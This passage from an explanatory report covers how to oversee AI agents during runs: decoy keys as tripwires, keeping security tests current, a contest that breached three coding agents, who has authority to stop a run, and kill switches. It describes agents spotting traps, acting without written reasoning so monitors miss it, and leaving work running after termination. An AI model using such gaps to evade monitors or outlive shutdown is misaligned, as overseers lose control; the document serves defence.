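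A decoy inside the virtual machine tests the agent's disposition, because nothing in the environment stops the agent from opening it. A fake access key works well. It should give access to nothing and raise an alert when anyone tries to use it. An agent might recognise the key as a trap, so an untouched decoy is weak evidence of good behaviour. An agent might also open the decoy innocently while looking for invoices, but trying the key would be harder to explain. OpenAI is adding similar decoys, which it calls deception-based tripwires, to its research systems.

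A test result also goes out of date. If weekly software updates each have an independent 1% chance of opening a gap, the chance that at least one does so within a year is

$$1 - 0.99^{52} \approx 41\%$$

With an annual test, such a gap would stay open for about six months on average. The owner's script takes seconds, so she can use it before every run. OpenAI also warns that several changes that each seem unrelated to security can combine to open a gap. It is developing tools that use its own models to keep testing its controls.

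Outside testers find flaws that developers miss. Rashidi describes a 2026 hacking contest in Berlin where entrants had to cross a real security boundary in a coding agent through ordinary use. They demonstrated flaws in all three available agents: Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Several entries used flaws that the vendor already knew about, which suggests that other attackers could find them too.

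The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier security testing second among the most cost-effective priorities. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such testing and could gain from the recommendation. Irregular was also the testing partner in the Anthropic and Meta incidents, so someone outside the firm needs to check its own boundaries.

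### Who can stop a run

A test or an alarm is of little use unless someone has the authority to act on it. In guidance from May, described by DIGIT, the NCSC wants organisations to decide who is accountable before they connect an agent to real systems or data. New Business adds that the people responsible need both the power and an incentive to intervene. A researcher who stops an expensive run over a false alarm may have to explain the waste to colleagues, but usually faces no consequences for letting it continue.

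OpenAI's 30-minute rule changes that incentive. The company now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and such monitoring can miss actions that a model takes without writing out its reasoning.

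Even a prompt response leaves time for damage. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity, so a pause could come an hour after detection. The July agents exchanged an average of roughly 490 messages and files an hour. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. In *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests*, Paganini (2026) welcomes such shutdown tools but argues they should be the last line of defence.

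Ending the agent's process may not stop all its work, because the agent may have started other programs or left work running elsewhere. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to also be able to cut an agent's network access and its connection to the model. The owner could do this with a single command that closes the proxy, cancels the key and freezes the virtual machine. She should test the command during a harmless run and check in the proxy's log that the requests stopped.
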